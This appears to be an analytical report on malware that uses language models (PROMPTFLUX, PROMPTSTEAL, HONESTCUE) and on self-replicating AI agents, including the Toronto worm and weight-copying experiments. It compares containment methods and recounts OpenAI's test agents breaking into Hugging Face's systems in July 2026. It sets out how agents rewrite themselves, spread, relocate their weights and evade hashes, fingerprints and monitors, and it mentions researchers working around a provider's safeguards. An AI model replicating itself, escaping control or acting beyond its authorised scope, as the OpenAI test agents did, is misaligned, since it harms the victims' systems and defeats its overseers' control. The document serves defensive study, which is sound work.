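Simile's engine only rewrote the same calculations in different forms, so a defender could in principle simplify two copies until they matched. That does not work for two programs that encrypt files with different algorithms, because they produce different output from the same file. Both serve the attacker's purpose, but a scanner can detect that shared purpose only from broader features, such as reading many files and then contacting a server.

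A model can also work from source code or a plain-language description, so an attacker no longer needs the rare skill of writing a metamorphic engine. But someone still has to notice when the result does not work. Hutchins, who posed as a beginner while trying to get malware from models, told Scholes (2026, *AI malware*) that the results usually failed to run.

Language models are less reliable than the better mutation engines of the past. Yetiser found that the Mutation Engine of 1992 appeared to produce correct code every time. Without repeated requests, Opus 4.6 completed 79 of 100 programs when it wasn't asked for variety and 63 of 100 when it was. Testing and repair made up the shortfall, but these are practical on an attacker's own computer and difficult on a victim's machine. Models still perform far better than in 2023, when Hutchins argued that ChatGPT could not combine several components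 into a working program.

Hutchins's other argument from that time has held up better. In Scholes, he says that self-rewriting code "is not a technique that requires AI", and that criminals can already buy tools that do it very well. LLMalMorph's narrow lead over Malguise supports him. He adds that models tend to give the most common answer, which in malware is also the one scanners know best. The experiment with Opus 4.6 supports this only when the model wasn't asked for variety. When it was given a record of the versions it had already written, it moved away from its usual answers. Hutchins was speaking to Expel, a company that sells threat detection, and was giving his expert judgement rather than reporting measurements.

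Language models leave recognisable patterns in the code they write. Hutchins says he identified the model behind one state-backed group's malware partly from the emojis in the code's comments. Defenders once recognised mutation engines by similar regularities, but a language model's style is a less reliable sign of malware because legitimate programmers use the same models. A signature for that style would flag their software too.

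The older viruses carried their engines, but Codestral takes up 12 gigabytes and needs a powerful graphics card, so malware could hardly bring it along unnoticed. An attacker can keep the model on his own server, as Storm's operators did with their packer, and then defenders never see the model or the description it works from. If the malware contacts a model from the victim's machine, as BlackMamba did and PROMPTFLUX and other captured samples have done since, it usually has to carry its requests. Defenders can use those requests as a signature, and they can cut the malware off from the model by blocking the connection.

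A commercial provider can also refuse requests or close the account. Hortea and colleagues had to work around Anthropic's safeguards for their experiment. Running a model locally leaves no account for a provider to close, but the model may still refuse, as Codestral often did when it recognised malware.

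## Malware that calls language models in the field, 2025 to November 2026

In early June 2025, Google's threat researchers found a malicious script designed to have a language model rewrite it. They named it PROMPTFLUX. More than two years earlier, the security companies CyberArk and HYAS Labs had demonstrated malware that fetched code from a model, but PROMPTFLUX seemed to come from criminals. It contacted Gemini, Google's own model, so Google could cut off its access.

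### What PROMPTFLUX could do

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (5 November 2025) describes PROMPTFLUX as a dropper, a program that puts other software on a computer. It ran a decoy installer to distract the user, tried to copy itself to removable drives and shared network folders, and sent requests to Gemini with an access key stored in its code. An access key is a string of characters that a provider issues to a customer to identify and bill the customer's requests, and is unrelated to the encryption keys of older viruses.

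Google found several versions of the malware. One periodically prompted Gemini for code that would evade antivirus software and saved the responses in a log file. But its author had commented out the function for updating the script, so the computer skipped it and the malware never used the saved code to change itself.

Another version prompted Gemini to rewrite the entire script every hour. Each new script had to keep the decoy, the access key and the rewriting procedure so that it could repeat the process. A program that worked this way would be metamorphic, with its rewriting engine on Google's computers. Google describes these instructions but does not report a series of rewritten copies from infected machines.

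Google concluded that PROMPTFLUX was still in development or testing. Some features were incomplete, and the script capped its requests to Gemini. The samples could not compromise a victim's computer or network. Google disabled the associated assets and used what it had learned to make Gemini refuse such requests. It did not link the script to a known group, but the file names suggested a financial motive. One imitated an installer for a screen recorder.

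If the hourly version had worked on 100 computers, it would have produced 2,400 different files a day. It would also have had the problem of the older metamorphic viruses, which passed their mistakes on to their descendants. Suppose each rewrite works with a probability of 95% and nothing tests the result. After a day, the script would still work on

0.95²⁴ ≈ 0.29

or 29% of the infected computers. Google mentions no step in which PROMPTFLUX tested a new version before saving it.

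### Programs that get commands or parts from a model

Other captured programs use a model without changing their own code. APT28, a hacking group that Google attributes to the Russian government, used one against Ukraine in June 2025. Google calls it PROMPTSTEAL, and CERT-UA, Ukraine's computer emergency team, calls it LAMEHUG. It was disguised as an image generator. While the user made pictures, it prompted Qwen, a model hosted by Hugging Face, for Windows commands that would collect information about the computer and copy documents. It ran the commands without checking them and sent the results to the attackers. This was the first time Google had seen malware query a language model in a live operation.

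The model may word the commands differently each time, so a signature for them could fail. But the program that requests the commands stays the same, as do the requests it contains. Later samples had added obfuscation and a new way of contacting the attackers' server, which Google attributes to continued development of the malware.

PROMPTLOCK is ransomware that uses a language model to write scripts that search, steal and encrypt files. According to NYU Tandon's *Google Uncovers Malware Using LLMs to Operate and Evade Detection*, the engineering school's researchers built it as a proof of concept, and the security company ESET at first mistook it for an active threat.

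HONESTCUE, which Google first observed in September 2025, asks Gemini for the source code of its second stage, compiles it in memory and runs it. The second stage then downloads and starts another piece of malware. The February edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) states that HONESTCUE does not use the model to update itself. A single user had uploaded the samples to VirusTotal, with small changes from one to the next, possibly to test them against antivirus products. Google suspected that the developer was one person or a small group, still at the proof-of-concept stage.

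The May edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) briefly describes HONESTCUE as malware that prompts Gemini for help modifying itself. This contradicts the February analysis, and the wording closely resembles Google's earlier description of PROMPTFLUX. The February analysis is more reliable because it explains how the samples work and reproduces their requests.

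PROMPTSPY is Android malware that ESET first identified in February 2026, according to The Next Web. It sends Gemini a goal and a text description of the elements on the screen, such as buttons. Gemini returns an action and coordinates, and PROMPTSPY simulates the corresponding tap or swipe. Early reports described it using Gemini only to keep the malicious app in the phone's list of recent apps, but Google found that the operators could supply other goals. PROMPTSPY can also record and replay a PIN or unlock pattern, and it blocks taps on the "Uninstall" button by placing an invisible layer over it.

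Analysts had a version of CLOSEDQUORUM with placeholder text instead of working access keys, so that version could not have obtained anything from a model.

| Program | Function | Status | Does its own code change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| PROMPTFLUX | installs other software; asks Gemini for new versions of itself | experimental; could not compromise a victim | intended, but switched off in one version; another requests an hourly rewrite |
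| PROMPTSTEAL / LAMEHUG | steals documents and system information with commands from Qwen | used against Ukraine | no |
| PROMPTLOCK | ransomware that runs scripts written by a model | university proof of concept | no, only the scripts vary |
| HONESTCUE | starts other malware with code from Gemini | probably a proof of concept | no, only the second stage can vary |
| PROMPTSPY | controls a phone with actions chosen by Gemini | captured; Google found no copies in its app store | no |
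| CLOSEDQUORUM | calls language models | analysed with placeholder keys | not demonstrated |

### How "self-evolving" malware reached the headlines

Google's public summary of the November 2025 findings did not make these distinctions. Google wrote that attackers were using malware that could "change its code on the fly to bypass detection systems". SiliconANGLE's headline, *Google warns that a new era of self-evolving, AI-driven malware has begun* (2025), went further.

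The full report listed five malware families with new AI features and gave the status of each. Three had appeared in real operations: PROMPTSTEAL, a program named FRUITSHELL, and a password and token stealer named QUIETVAULT. None of the three rewrites itself. FRUITSHELL's AI feature is a set of fixed prompts meant to mislead security products that use a language model. Google classed PROMPTFLUX, the only family designed to rewrite its code, as experimental. The evidence supports the claims that attackers have used malware that calls a model and that someone has tried to build malware that uses one to rewrite itself. It does not show that self-rewriting malware worked against a victim.

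Attackers had more success with a simpler technique, in which they use a model to disguise malware before deploying it. In May 2026 Google described two such programs, CANFAIL and LONGSTREAM, which were used against Ukrainian organisations in intrusions that Google linked to Russia. Both contain large amounts of decoy code. LONGSTREAM checks the computer's daylight-saving setting 32 times for no purpose. The model left comments in CANFAIL explaining that certain blocks were unused.

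This is a new source of the junk instructions that mutation engines inserted in the 1990s. A model can write junk that looks like ordinary administrative code, which is harder to filter out than meaningless instructions. But 32 identical queries also form a pattern that a scanner can detect. Google does not report how well either program evaded detection.

### Unit 42's search for 405 files

Single samples don't show how common such malware is. In *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (2026), Unit 42 tried to measure this by searching customers' computers for 405 known files. The files came from VirusTotal, published research, and WildFire, a sandbox service run by Unit 42's parent company, Palo Alto Networks. The researchers included any malware with a connection to AI. The connection could be a working component, the way the malware reached its victims, or only a name, as with a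 cryptocurrency miner with "ChatGPT" in its file name.

Unit 42 found 12 of the 405 files, or 3%, on customers' computers. A separate search of files that firewalls and computers had sent to WildFire found about 15 to 20. Many of the remaining files were clearly research code. Some were set to attack only the machine they ran on, and some ransomware demanded payment to a Bitcoin address from which nobody can recover money. Others came from companies testing their own defences, or were conventional malware with an AI product's name. Unit 42 does not give a number for each group.

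The 12 files belonged to five families:

- Eight were variants of FunkSec, ransomware that several researchers believe its authors wrote partly with a language model. Unit 42's text mentions seven, but its list of hashes has eight, which is the number needed to reach 12.
- One was a fake recipe program named Recipe Lister.
- One installed the Oyster backdoor under the guise of Dropbox.
- One was Rhadamanthys, which steals information.
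- One was a program component that imitated part of a Chinese antivirus product.

Unit 42 does not describe any of these as calling a model at runtime. Its statement that AI "changes how the code is authored, not how it executes" may be true of them, but PROMPTSTEAL and HONESTCUE both get part of what they execute from a model.

All 12 samples triggered alerts, and Unit 42 reports that its company's products blocked every one directed at a customer. Recipe Lister, for example, had a valid digital signature, which at first kept static checks from flagging it. But hardly any other software in the affected organisations had the same signer, and the file's bytes looked almost perfectly random, a sign of packing or encryption. The product treated both as suspicious, and a sandbox run then confirmed that the file was malicious. Defenders had used all of these methods before language models could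 write malware.

Detecting all 12 files is limited evidence of a high detection rate, because a product that catches 78% of such files would still have about a 5% chance of catching all 12. The eight FunkSec variants share most of their code, so it may be fairer to count five families instead of 12 files. A product with a 55% detection rate would have about a 5% chance of catching all five. Palo Alto Networks sells the product, so it had an interest in the result.

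A larger problem is that Unit 42's count, published in August 2026, uses data from customers' computers that run only from December 2024 to June 2025. The data end in the month when Google identified PROMPTFLUX and PROMPTSTEAL, and before anyone had reported HONESTCUE or PROMPTSPY. The count therefore provides little evidence about 2026.

The search also worked by hash, so it could measure only the spread of particular files. If PROMPTFLUX had rewritten itself every hour on a customer's computer, the search would have found it only if Unit 42 had that hour's version. Ordinary repacked malware would have caused the same problem. Unit 42 did not look up a comparable set of conventional malware, so nobody can tell whether 3% is unusually low.

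The FunkSec variants on customers' computers dated from 1 to 6 January 2025, and Unit 42 considers several builds in six days a sign that a language model helped. This inference has a similar weakness, because the Storm Worm's operators repacked their program far more often without a language model. A new build involves more than repacking, but a programmer can still compile small changes several times a day.

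### Google's assessments from February to November 2026

Google's view of the threat changed during 2026, mostly because of how attackers used agents. In February, Google Threat Intelligence Group had not seen government-backed groups achieve "breakthrough capabilities that fundamentally alter the threat landscape". Attackers used Gemini to research targets, write phishing messages and correct code. Google knew of a tool that advertised autonomous agents but had no evidence that anyone had used those capabilities in an attack.

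By May, Google Threat Intelligence Group was describing "industrial-scale application" of AI models. For the first time, it had found a previously unknown software flaw that it believed criminals had discovered and exploited with a model's help. The attack program bypassed two-factor authentication in a web administration tool but required a valid password. Google inferred the model's involvement from the code's tutorial-style explanations and invented severity score. It also reported that a suspected Chinese group had used agents to look for weaknesses at a Japanese technology company.

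The September report included an attack that went further. An intruder broke into an organisation's cloud account and used agents there to collect thousands of other people's login credentials in under six hours, according to Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026). The agents managed the scanning, fixed problems as they arose and switched between internet addresses. Google still had not seen anyone use a fully autonomous attack system against real targets.

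On 16 November Google reported finding a system named exploit_agent on an unprotected server. Kumari, in *Google flags first autonomous AI cyberattack, warns of growing threats*, and NTN24's *Google lanza preocupante advertencia sobre la IA en manos de ciberdelincuentes* describe how it worked:

1. It watched for security updates to popular web software.
2. It compared the code before and after each update to infer which flaw the update had repaired.
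3. It wrote a program to exploit that flaw on computers whose owners had not yet installed the update.
4. It ran the exploit without waiting for a person.

The server also held data stolen from victims and scripts for exploring a network after a break-in. Its operator seemed interested in French media, entertainment and education websites.

Headlines about an "autonomous cyberattack" need some qualification. enikos.gr's *Google* (2026) reports that the threat had reached stage 5 of Google's own scale, in which models carry out several stages of an attack with at least one human operator. Infosecurity Magazine's *Fully Autonomous Agentic Attacks Are Three Months Away, Google Warns* reports that Google expected sophisticated, fully autonomous attacks within three to six months. These statements are compatible if exploit_agent found and exploited flaws alone but a person still set it up and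 chose what to do with it. Google also used the report to promote its AI Threat Defense service, which the company's *The era of autonomous attacks has arrived* turns to directly after describing the threat.

The November findings concern automated attacks, not malware that mutates. Hindustan Times' *Threat actors using AI to mount cyberattacks, often without human help* quotes John Hultquist, chief analyst of Google's threat group, as saying that attackers mostly still exploited known, unpatched flaws, only faster and on a larger scale. Vulnerability signatures can still stop these exploits, but defenders have less time to write them because a security update reveals the flaw to attackers and defenders at the same time.

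Google found that attackers' agent systems have models write single-use attack code, so a hash from one victim doesn't help the next, as with Storm's repacked files. But according to Infosecurity Magazine, attackers were giving up stealth for speed, and the systems left recognisable identifiers and traces in their code. Google responded with rules that look for the behaviour and volume of activity typical of ARTEX, the best known of these systems. *Recent Trends and Tactics of Agentic AI Attacks* (Dekel and Fakterman, 2026), published a week later, also found that attackers' agents used standard tools and left distinct traces. Google expects stealth to improve.

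The November report also covers CAIRN, an open-source attack framework that attackers had used against American aerospace targets. Talos, Cisco's threat research group, has a separate analysis tool with the same name.

### What malware that calls a model has to carry

A program that relies on an outside model has to identify itself to the provider, tell the model what to do and connect to it. Each step gives defenders something to recognise, even if the rest of the code changes.

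The access key is the most exact of the three. A rewriting model can rename or reorder almost everything in a script, but the provider will reject a key with one wrong character, so the hourly version of PROMPTFLUX had to pass on its key unaltered. A key also makes a good signature because a harmless file will practically never contain the same one. Thirty random characters with 64 possibilities each can form 64³⁰, or about 10⁵⁴, different strings. Malware can store the key scrambled differently in each copy, but it must restore the key before sending a request. A scanner that examines memory at that moment can find it, just as emulators found the decrypted bodies of polymorphic viruses.

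Prompts are less reliable as signatures because their wording can change as long as the meaning stays the same. A model could reword its own instructions along with the rest of the script. Prompts can also look harmless. HONESTCUE's prompts read like ordinary programming exercises, and Google notes that nobody would consider them malicious out of context. A signature for the exact wording would catch only copies that share it, but a looser rule for similar requests would also flag legitimate software.

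The malware's connection to a model provider is the hardest trace to hide, but also the easiest to confuse with normal work. Suppose 2,000 of a company's 10,000 computers use AI tools every day, and one other computer is infected. An alarm for every connection to a provider would flag 2,001 computers. If the company lists the programs that may contact a provider, the alarm can ignore those and flag only the rest. It would then flag a script passed off as a screen recorder, whatever the script's code looked like.

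Providers can also disable an access key. Every copy of the malware that depends on that key then loses the model at once, including copies that no scanner has seen, and defenders don't have to deliver a signature to each computer. The effect depends on what the malware uses the model for. PROMPTFLUX would stop changing, so an ordinary signature could match the last version on each machine. PROMPTSTEAL would have no commands to run, and HONESTCUE would have no second stage. PROMPTSPY would lose its automatic control of the screen, but its operators might still be able to control the phone themselves.

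PROMPTSPY starts with a built-in access key, but its operators can send it a new one from their server while it is running. Blocking a key, or using it as a signature, therefore works only until the operators replace it. Defenders can instead block the server, which the program must reach to receive a new key, but the operators can also send the running program a new server address.

Attackers can also get more keys. Google described a black market in stolen ones in February, and PROMPTSTEAL probably used stolen credentials to reach Qwen. According to NTN24, thieves who took over companies' cloud accounts in 2026 to use their models sometimes ran up charges of more than $100,000 in a day. Google wrote in September that the cost of good models and computing power was still one of the main barriers for attackers. The sellers of Xanthorox advertised it as an independent, self-hosted AI, but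 it ran on Gemini and other companies' products, and Google disabled the accounts behind it.

Attackers who run their own models do not depend on a provider. The exploit_agent system was connected to both commercial and locally hosted models, so closing its commercial accounts might not have stopped it.

QUIETVAULT steals access tokens for software-development services, then uses AI command-line tools already installed on the victim's computer to search for more secrets. It needs no access key of its own, and any connection to a model provider comes from a program that the owner installed. A company that blocked the connection would also stop its own programmers from using the tool, but a scanner can still look for the prompt, which the malware contains.

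## Which containment methods would fail against agents that change themselves

A virus is a single program, so its author could only vary its code. An agent has several parts that can change separately, and each containment method depends on only some of them. Four kinds of change matter here:

- An agent can edit its scaffold, the code and text around the model, within seconds.
- It can alter its weights by training them further or by converting the file. Training usually takes powerful hardware.
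- It can revise its plan of action, meaning which machine it attacks next and how. No file has to change for this.
- It can change its location by copying itself to another machine or by using a model that runs elsewhere.

An agent can replace its entire scaffold and still run on the same weights. It can also attack every machine differently without changing any of its files.

### A scaffold that rewrites itself

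*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a research system that rewrites its own scaffold. The system is named after the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that changes its code only after proving that the change is an improvement. Such proofs are impossible in practice, so the researchers tested each new version instead.

They started with one agent, a language model with a command line and a file editor. The system then went through these steps 80 times:

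1. It picked an agent from an archive of earlier versions, favouring those with high scores and few descendants.
2. That agent examined the logs of its own test results, proposed a new feature and added it to its own code.
3. The system tested the new version on programming tasks.
4. It added the version to the archive if the code ran and could still edit other code. Otherwise it discarded the version.

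The share of tasks solved rose from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench, a collection of real programming problems, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages. More important for containment, the underlying model's weights were frozen, and the agents could not modify the program that ran the archive. A hash of one version's scaffold would not match the next, but all versions made their changes with the same model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. That model ran on its provider's computers, where a scanner on the agent's machine could not inspect it.

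The fourth step resembles a constraint on metamorphic viruses, which had to be able to analyse their own output to keep changing. Here, a separate program did the checking. An agent on someone else's computer would have to test its new versions itself or risk breaking, as PROMPTFLUX would have.

Later systems can change more of themselves. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes Live-SWE-Agent, which alters its scaffold, mainly its tools, while it works on a task. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) mentions Hyperagents and Gödel Agent, which can also edit the procedure they use to modify themselves. A defender therefore can't count on finding the same rewriting routine in every version.

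### The Toronto worm

In June 2026, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, led from the University of Toronto, presented a worm built around an open-weight language model, which anyone can download (*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*). Older worms carried a fixed set of attacks, but this one examined each machine it found, looked for a weakness and wrote an attack to suit it. When an attack failed, it could try another.

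The test network was isolated from the internet and had 33 virtual machines, some with Linux and some with Windows, including imitations of devices such as cameras and sensors. The researchers planted at least one weakness in each machine, such as a well-known software flaw or a default password. They ran the experiment 15 times, each time starting one agent on one machine and leaving it alone for seven days.

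On average, the worm correctly identified 31.3 weaknesses, gained administrator access to 23.1 machines and started a working copy of itself on 20.4. The longest chain of copies reached seven generations. Guan and colleagues write that the worm exploited 73.8% of the network, and TechTarget's *Researchers build autonomous AI worm that can reason and adapt* repeats the figure, but 23.1 of the network's 33 machines is 70%. Dividing 23.1 by 31.3 gives 73.8%, so the figure is probably the share of identified weaknesses that the worm exploited.

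Only 44% of the attempts to exploit a machine succeeded. Two thirds of the failures came from faulty attack code, such as a misplaced quotation mark, after the worm had chosen a suitable method. Copies of the worm could try again where others had failed. If every attempt had an independent 44% chance, at least one of five would succeed with a probability of

1 − 0.56⁵ ≈ 0.94

In practice the chances differed, because some machines gave way after a few attempts and others withstood many.

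The researchers also planted three flaws that became public in April and May 2026, after the model's training ended. The worm looked up published descriptions of them and succeeded in 41 of 67 attempts. A list of the attacks in the model's training data would therefore not have covered everything the worm could do.

The worm's plan varied from machine to machine, and its location changed with each copy. The model's weights stayed the same because the researchers did not train it further. Some replicas altered their own code, although the researchers had not told the worm to improve its scaffold.

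### What defenders could see, and what experts doubted

The Toronto worm left obvious traces. Its copies reported back through unusual network ports, added login keys to the machines they took over, and tried stolen passwords on one machine after another. Guan and colleagues deliberately gave it no way to hide. They warn that criminals could use the same model to plan evasion, so a real AI worm may not leave these traces.

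The worm was also slow. It needed hundreds of requests to the model for each target and took about five days to reach half of the 33 machines, whereas Code-Red infected almost 360,000 machines in fourteen hours.

The network favoured an attacker because every machine could reach every other and none had antivirus software, endpoint detection or an active firewall. Trevor Horwitz, head of security at the company TrustNet, told TechTarget that real networks are "messy", with inconsistent settings and security tools that make it harder for a worm to spread. Dan Lahav of the security company Irregular says in The Star's *Scientists find way to supercharge dangerous computer ‘worms’ with AI* (2026) that AI systems are "unpredictable and clumsy" and that their odd behaviour can trigger defences. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) considers the experiment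 stronger evidence that such a worm can adapt than that it can stay hidden. The paper on the worm had not been peer reviewed when Mogensen (2026) reported on it in *Scientists just built a powerful AI computer worm*.

The main experiment also left out a difficult step, installing a language model on an infected machine. Language models usually run on graphics processors (GPUs), and five of the 33 machines represented computers that had one. To run 15 trials at once, however, the researchers served all the worm's requests from a shared pool of GPUs outside the test network. They tested installation separately, giving the worm administrator passwords at the start. It installed a working model and a copy of itself in 22 of 32 attempts (68.8%). It succeeded in 30 of 32 attempts when it only had to start a copy that relied on a model elsewhere.

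### Copying a model takes time

*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents could change location by copying model weights to another computer. An agent had to break into the computer through a flawed web application, copy a model and its scaffold there, and start the copy. Agents running Qwen3.6-27B, an open-weight model with 27 billion parameters, succeeded in 33% of attempts, and those running a larger Qwen model succeeded in 6 to 19%. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81%, but it copied Qwen's weights instead of its own, so the copy would run on a different and probably weaker model.

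The size of the weights makes such a move easier to notice than the spread of an older worm. Suppose a model has 70 billion parameters and stores each in 4 bits. Its size is

70,000,000,000 × 4 ÷ 8 = 35,000,000,000 bytes, or 35 gigabytes

On a connection of 100 megabits per second, the transfer takes

35,000,000,000 × 8 ÷ 100,000,000 = 2,800 seconds

or about 47 minutes. The whole Slammer worm was 376 bytes long, which takes 0.03 milliseconds at the same speed. The model is about 93 million times larger.

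The advantage to defenders depends on the connection speed. Inside a data centre with links of 10 gigabits per second, the same transfer takes 28 seconds. An agent may not have to send the weights, because the new machine could download an open-weight model from a public website. To a network monitor, this could look like a programmer's ordinary download.

Most infected machines don't need a copy of the weights. In Toronto, 28 of the 33 machines had no GPU. Help Net Security's *Autonomous AI-driven worm can reason its way through corporate networks* explains that such machines can send their requests to a model on another infected machine. A 10,000-word request is about 60 kilobytes, so 500 of them total about 30 megabytes, less than a thousandth of the size of the 35-gigabyte model. The model has to reach only a few machines, but all the others depend on a connection to one of them.

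### The methods compared

The table compares nine methods. "Inference" means the entry is based on how the method works or on a related experiment, not on a direct test against a self-changing agent.

| Method | What it recognises or restricts | Does a changed agent keep this feature? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| File hashes | exact copies of a file | scaffold: no; weights: yes, until someone edits or converts the file | inference from the Darwin Gödel Machine and the Toronto worm |
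| Content signatures | strings in the agent's files or in its attacks | often not, except for bytes that a known flaw requires | tests on older worms and model-written programs; inference for agents |
| Fingerprints of model weights | descent from a known model | often yes after retraining; no after a switch to another model | laboratory tests on models, not on worms |
| Behavioural detection | actions such as scanning and repeated logins | partly; it can vary its actions but must still find and enter machines | traces of the Toronto worm; alerts in one real incident |
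| Rate limiting | new connections, or the amount of data sent | a slow agent stays below connection limits; copying weights still takes much data | inference |
| Allowlisting | programs that nobody has approved | a new version is still unapproved, but the agent may work through approved tools | inference |
| Network segmentation | routes between machines | yes, it still needs a route | recommended by the Toronto researchers but not tested; inference |
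| Revoking credentials and provider access | passwords, keys and accounts | yes, until it obtains others or runs its own model | one real incident |
| Cutting off computing power | machines that can run the model | yes, it needs a model somewhere | inference from the Toronto worm |

### Hashes and content signatures

Hashes of scaffold files fail first, because any edit to a file changes its hash. The Toronto worm, however, used one unaltered model, so a single hash could have identified the weight file on every GPU machine that received an exact copy. That hash would also match every legitimate copy of the model, so an alarm makes sense only on machines where nobody is supposed to run it.

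A content signature works for longer if part of the code or attack has to stay constant. The programs that Claude Opus 4.6 wrote for Hortea and colleagues shared recognisable names, but only because the researchers had fixed those names. A vulnerability signature can also block an attack on a known flaw, however the agent writes the rest of the attack.

This doesn't help with weaknesses that involve no unusual input. When an agent logs in with a default password, for example, the message looks the same as one from the owner. The Toronto worm succeeded about as often with general weaknesses of this and other kinds (55%, averaged over machines) as with published flaws (52%). To contain a worm, a filter may have to stop over 90% of its infection attempts, which is harder when an agent switches to another weakness after a failure.

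### Recognising a model by its weights

Researchers have developed fingerprints that identify a model even after someone has modified it, mainly to detect unauthorised copies. A small example shows why a hash isn't enough. Suppose a network receives a number x and passes it to two units, which multiply it by 4 and by 5. The output is 2 times the first result plus 3 times the second:

2 × 4x + 3 × 5x = 23x

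The file contains the weights 4, 5, 2, 3. Swapping the two units changes them to 5, 4, 3, 2, and the output is still 23x. Doubling the first unit's input weight and halving its output weight gives 8, 5, 1, 3, and the output is again 23x. Each change gives the file a new hash without changing what the network computes. A layer with 4,096 units has more than 10¹³⁰⁰⁰ possible orders. The Regswap virus did something similar in 1998 by exchanging registers.

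According to *FNF* (2026), reordering and rescaling weights can defeat fingerprints that compare them directly. It proposes comparing how networks function. In one comparison, related models had a consistency score of 0.58, still clearly separate from the scores of unrelated models. *SELF* (2025) instead uses singular values and eigenvalues, which characterise a table of numbers and can stay the same when its rows and columns are reordered. In one test, the fingerprint of Llama2-7B still resembled the original after retraining had considerably reduced the model's performance. An agent that tried to escape this fingerprint by retraining might damage its own abilities first.

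Some fingerprints are less stable. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) compares several after further training, removal of parts of the model, storage at lower precision and merging with another model. Two existing fingerprints became clearly less similar on some retrained models, while the paper's new fingerprint stayed close to a perfect match on all of them. As with *SELF*, the best results come from the developers' tests of their own method.

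These tests assume that the examiner can access the model, but during an outbreak a scanner would first have to find it. An agent could encrypt the model file on disk, although it would have to decrypt the weights in memory to use them, just as a polymorphic virus had to decrypt its body. The agent could evade detection better by replacing the model. If it downloaded an unrelated open-weight model and kept its scaffold, the fingerprint would correctly match a different model, and the defender would learn nothing about the agent.

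### Watching behaviour and limiting speed

Bianco ranked an attacker's methods as the hardest thing to change. An agent that plans each attack afresh can change them more easily, but it still has to find machines, gain access to them and, if it spreads, start copies there. An agent on a small device also has to exchange messages with a model.

Failed attacks give defenders further opportunities. If each exploited machine in Toronto counts as one success, 23.1 successes at a rate of 44% mean about 52 attempts per run, of which 29 failed. Suppose a monitoring program notices each failure with an independent probability of 10%. It then notices at least one with a probability of

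1 − 0.9²⁹ ≈ 0.95

This supports Lahav's point about clumsy agents. But the network had no such program, so the 10% is an assumption. An analyst would also still have to pick out the real alarm from many false ones, and better models will make fewer failed attempts.

Limits on new connections, like Williamson's virus throttle, would barely affect the Toronto worm. Even if limited to one new machine per minute, a copy could contact all 33 machines in 33 minutes. The worm took five days to reach half of them because it spent its time on planning and failed attacks, which the throttle does not slow.

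A limit on outgoing data would matter more when an agent has to copy its model. If a machine may send only one gigabyte an hour to unfamiliar destinations, the 35-gigabyte model takes 35 hours to send instead of 47 minutes. But 35 infected machines could each send a different part and finish within an hour. The limit has no effect on small devices that only use a model running elsewhere, or on a machine that downloads the weights from a public website.

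### Approved programs and closed routes

To copy itself, the Toronto worm had to transfer its code, install supporting software and start a new process. On a GPU machine, it also had to start a program to run the model. A strict allowlist could block all of these steps, however often the agent had rewritten its scaffold, but Guan and colleagues did not try this.

Scripts remain the weak point of an allowlist. The Toronto worm, for example, used the command line and wrote scripts as it needed them. Computers on which programmers already use AI agents are the hardest to protect, because the interpreter, tools and model access that a hostile agent could use may already be installed and approved.

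Network segmentation, a milder version of Cohen's isolationism, blocks most traffic between sections of a network. If the 33 machines in Toronto had been split into three closed sections of 11, a worm that started in one section could have reached at most 11 machines.

Sections of a real network usually have to exchange some data. Suppose one vulnerable machine in the second section accepts connections from the first. If each attempt has an independent 44% chance of success, the worm has a 94% chance of crossing within five attempts, and if it does, the division has only delayed it. If the machine has no weakness that the worm can exploit, more attempts don't help. A stolen password that works in both sections can also let the worm across, even without a software flaw.

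Guan and colleagues recommend dividing networks into small sections and verifying identity at every access instead of trusting whoever is already inside. Separating the GPU machines from small devices might also help, because a copy on a camera or printer would then have no local model to use and would have to contact one outside the network.

### How the Hugging Face incident came to light

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Both companies published accounts of how they noticed the agents and what they cut off.

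| Date | What they noticed | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | A tool at OpenAI flagged a port sweep, a search for services that accept connections | Staff on call traced it to a test and advised that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | OpenAI received an alert after an internal software service had failed; staff found an unauthorised account | They took the service offline and revoked the agents' credentials |
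| Between 13 and 16 July | Hugging Face's monitoring system linked several suspicious signals | It revoked and replaced credentials and rebuilt the affected machines |
| 19 and 20 July | OpenAI detected suspicious activity on its own systems and connected it with the break-in | It began containment and contacted Hugging Face |

By the companies' accounts, none of these alerts came from recognising a known file. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the agents worked from many short-lived computers and kept moving their control system. Blocking one address would probably have helped only briefly. But the agents also left more than 17,000 recorded events, and a language model that sorted security data helped find the pattern.

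OpenAI's first alert came two weeks before the agents broke into Hugging Face. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the company's report shows that it missed or did not act on several such signs. In June the monitoring worked, but the people who received the alert had an explanation that made it seem harmless, a problem that a better detector would not have solved.

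Revoking a credential, like disabling a malware author's access key, affects every copy that uses it, but only until the agent finds another. OpenAI revoked its agents' credentials on 5 July and resumed testing two days later, and agents then found Hugging Face users' credentials exposed on the internet. Willison (2026) points out in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that when OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke the credentials OpenAI had identified, Hugging Face had already done so.

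Hugging Face reports that it removed the intruders. It had also closed the flaw they came through, rebuilt machines and tightened the rules on what its computer clusters would run, so nobody can tell how much the revocation contributed.

Cutting off access to commercial models would have affected most of the samples captured in 2025 and 2026, but not the Toronto worm, which used a model that didn't depend on a provider. An agent with its own model could also use commercial models through stolen access keys, and closing those accounts would slow it but not stop it.

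### Taking away the machines that run the model

An agent can replace its scaffold, weights, plan and location, but it still needs a computer that can run a model. Guan and colleagues argue that defenders can't easily exploit this need, because the worm's copies share their GPUs and redirect requests when one becomes unavailable. They state that disabling any subset of the infected machines would not neutralise the worm.

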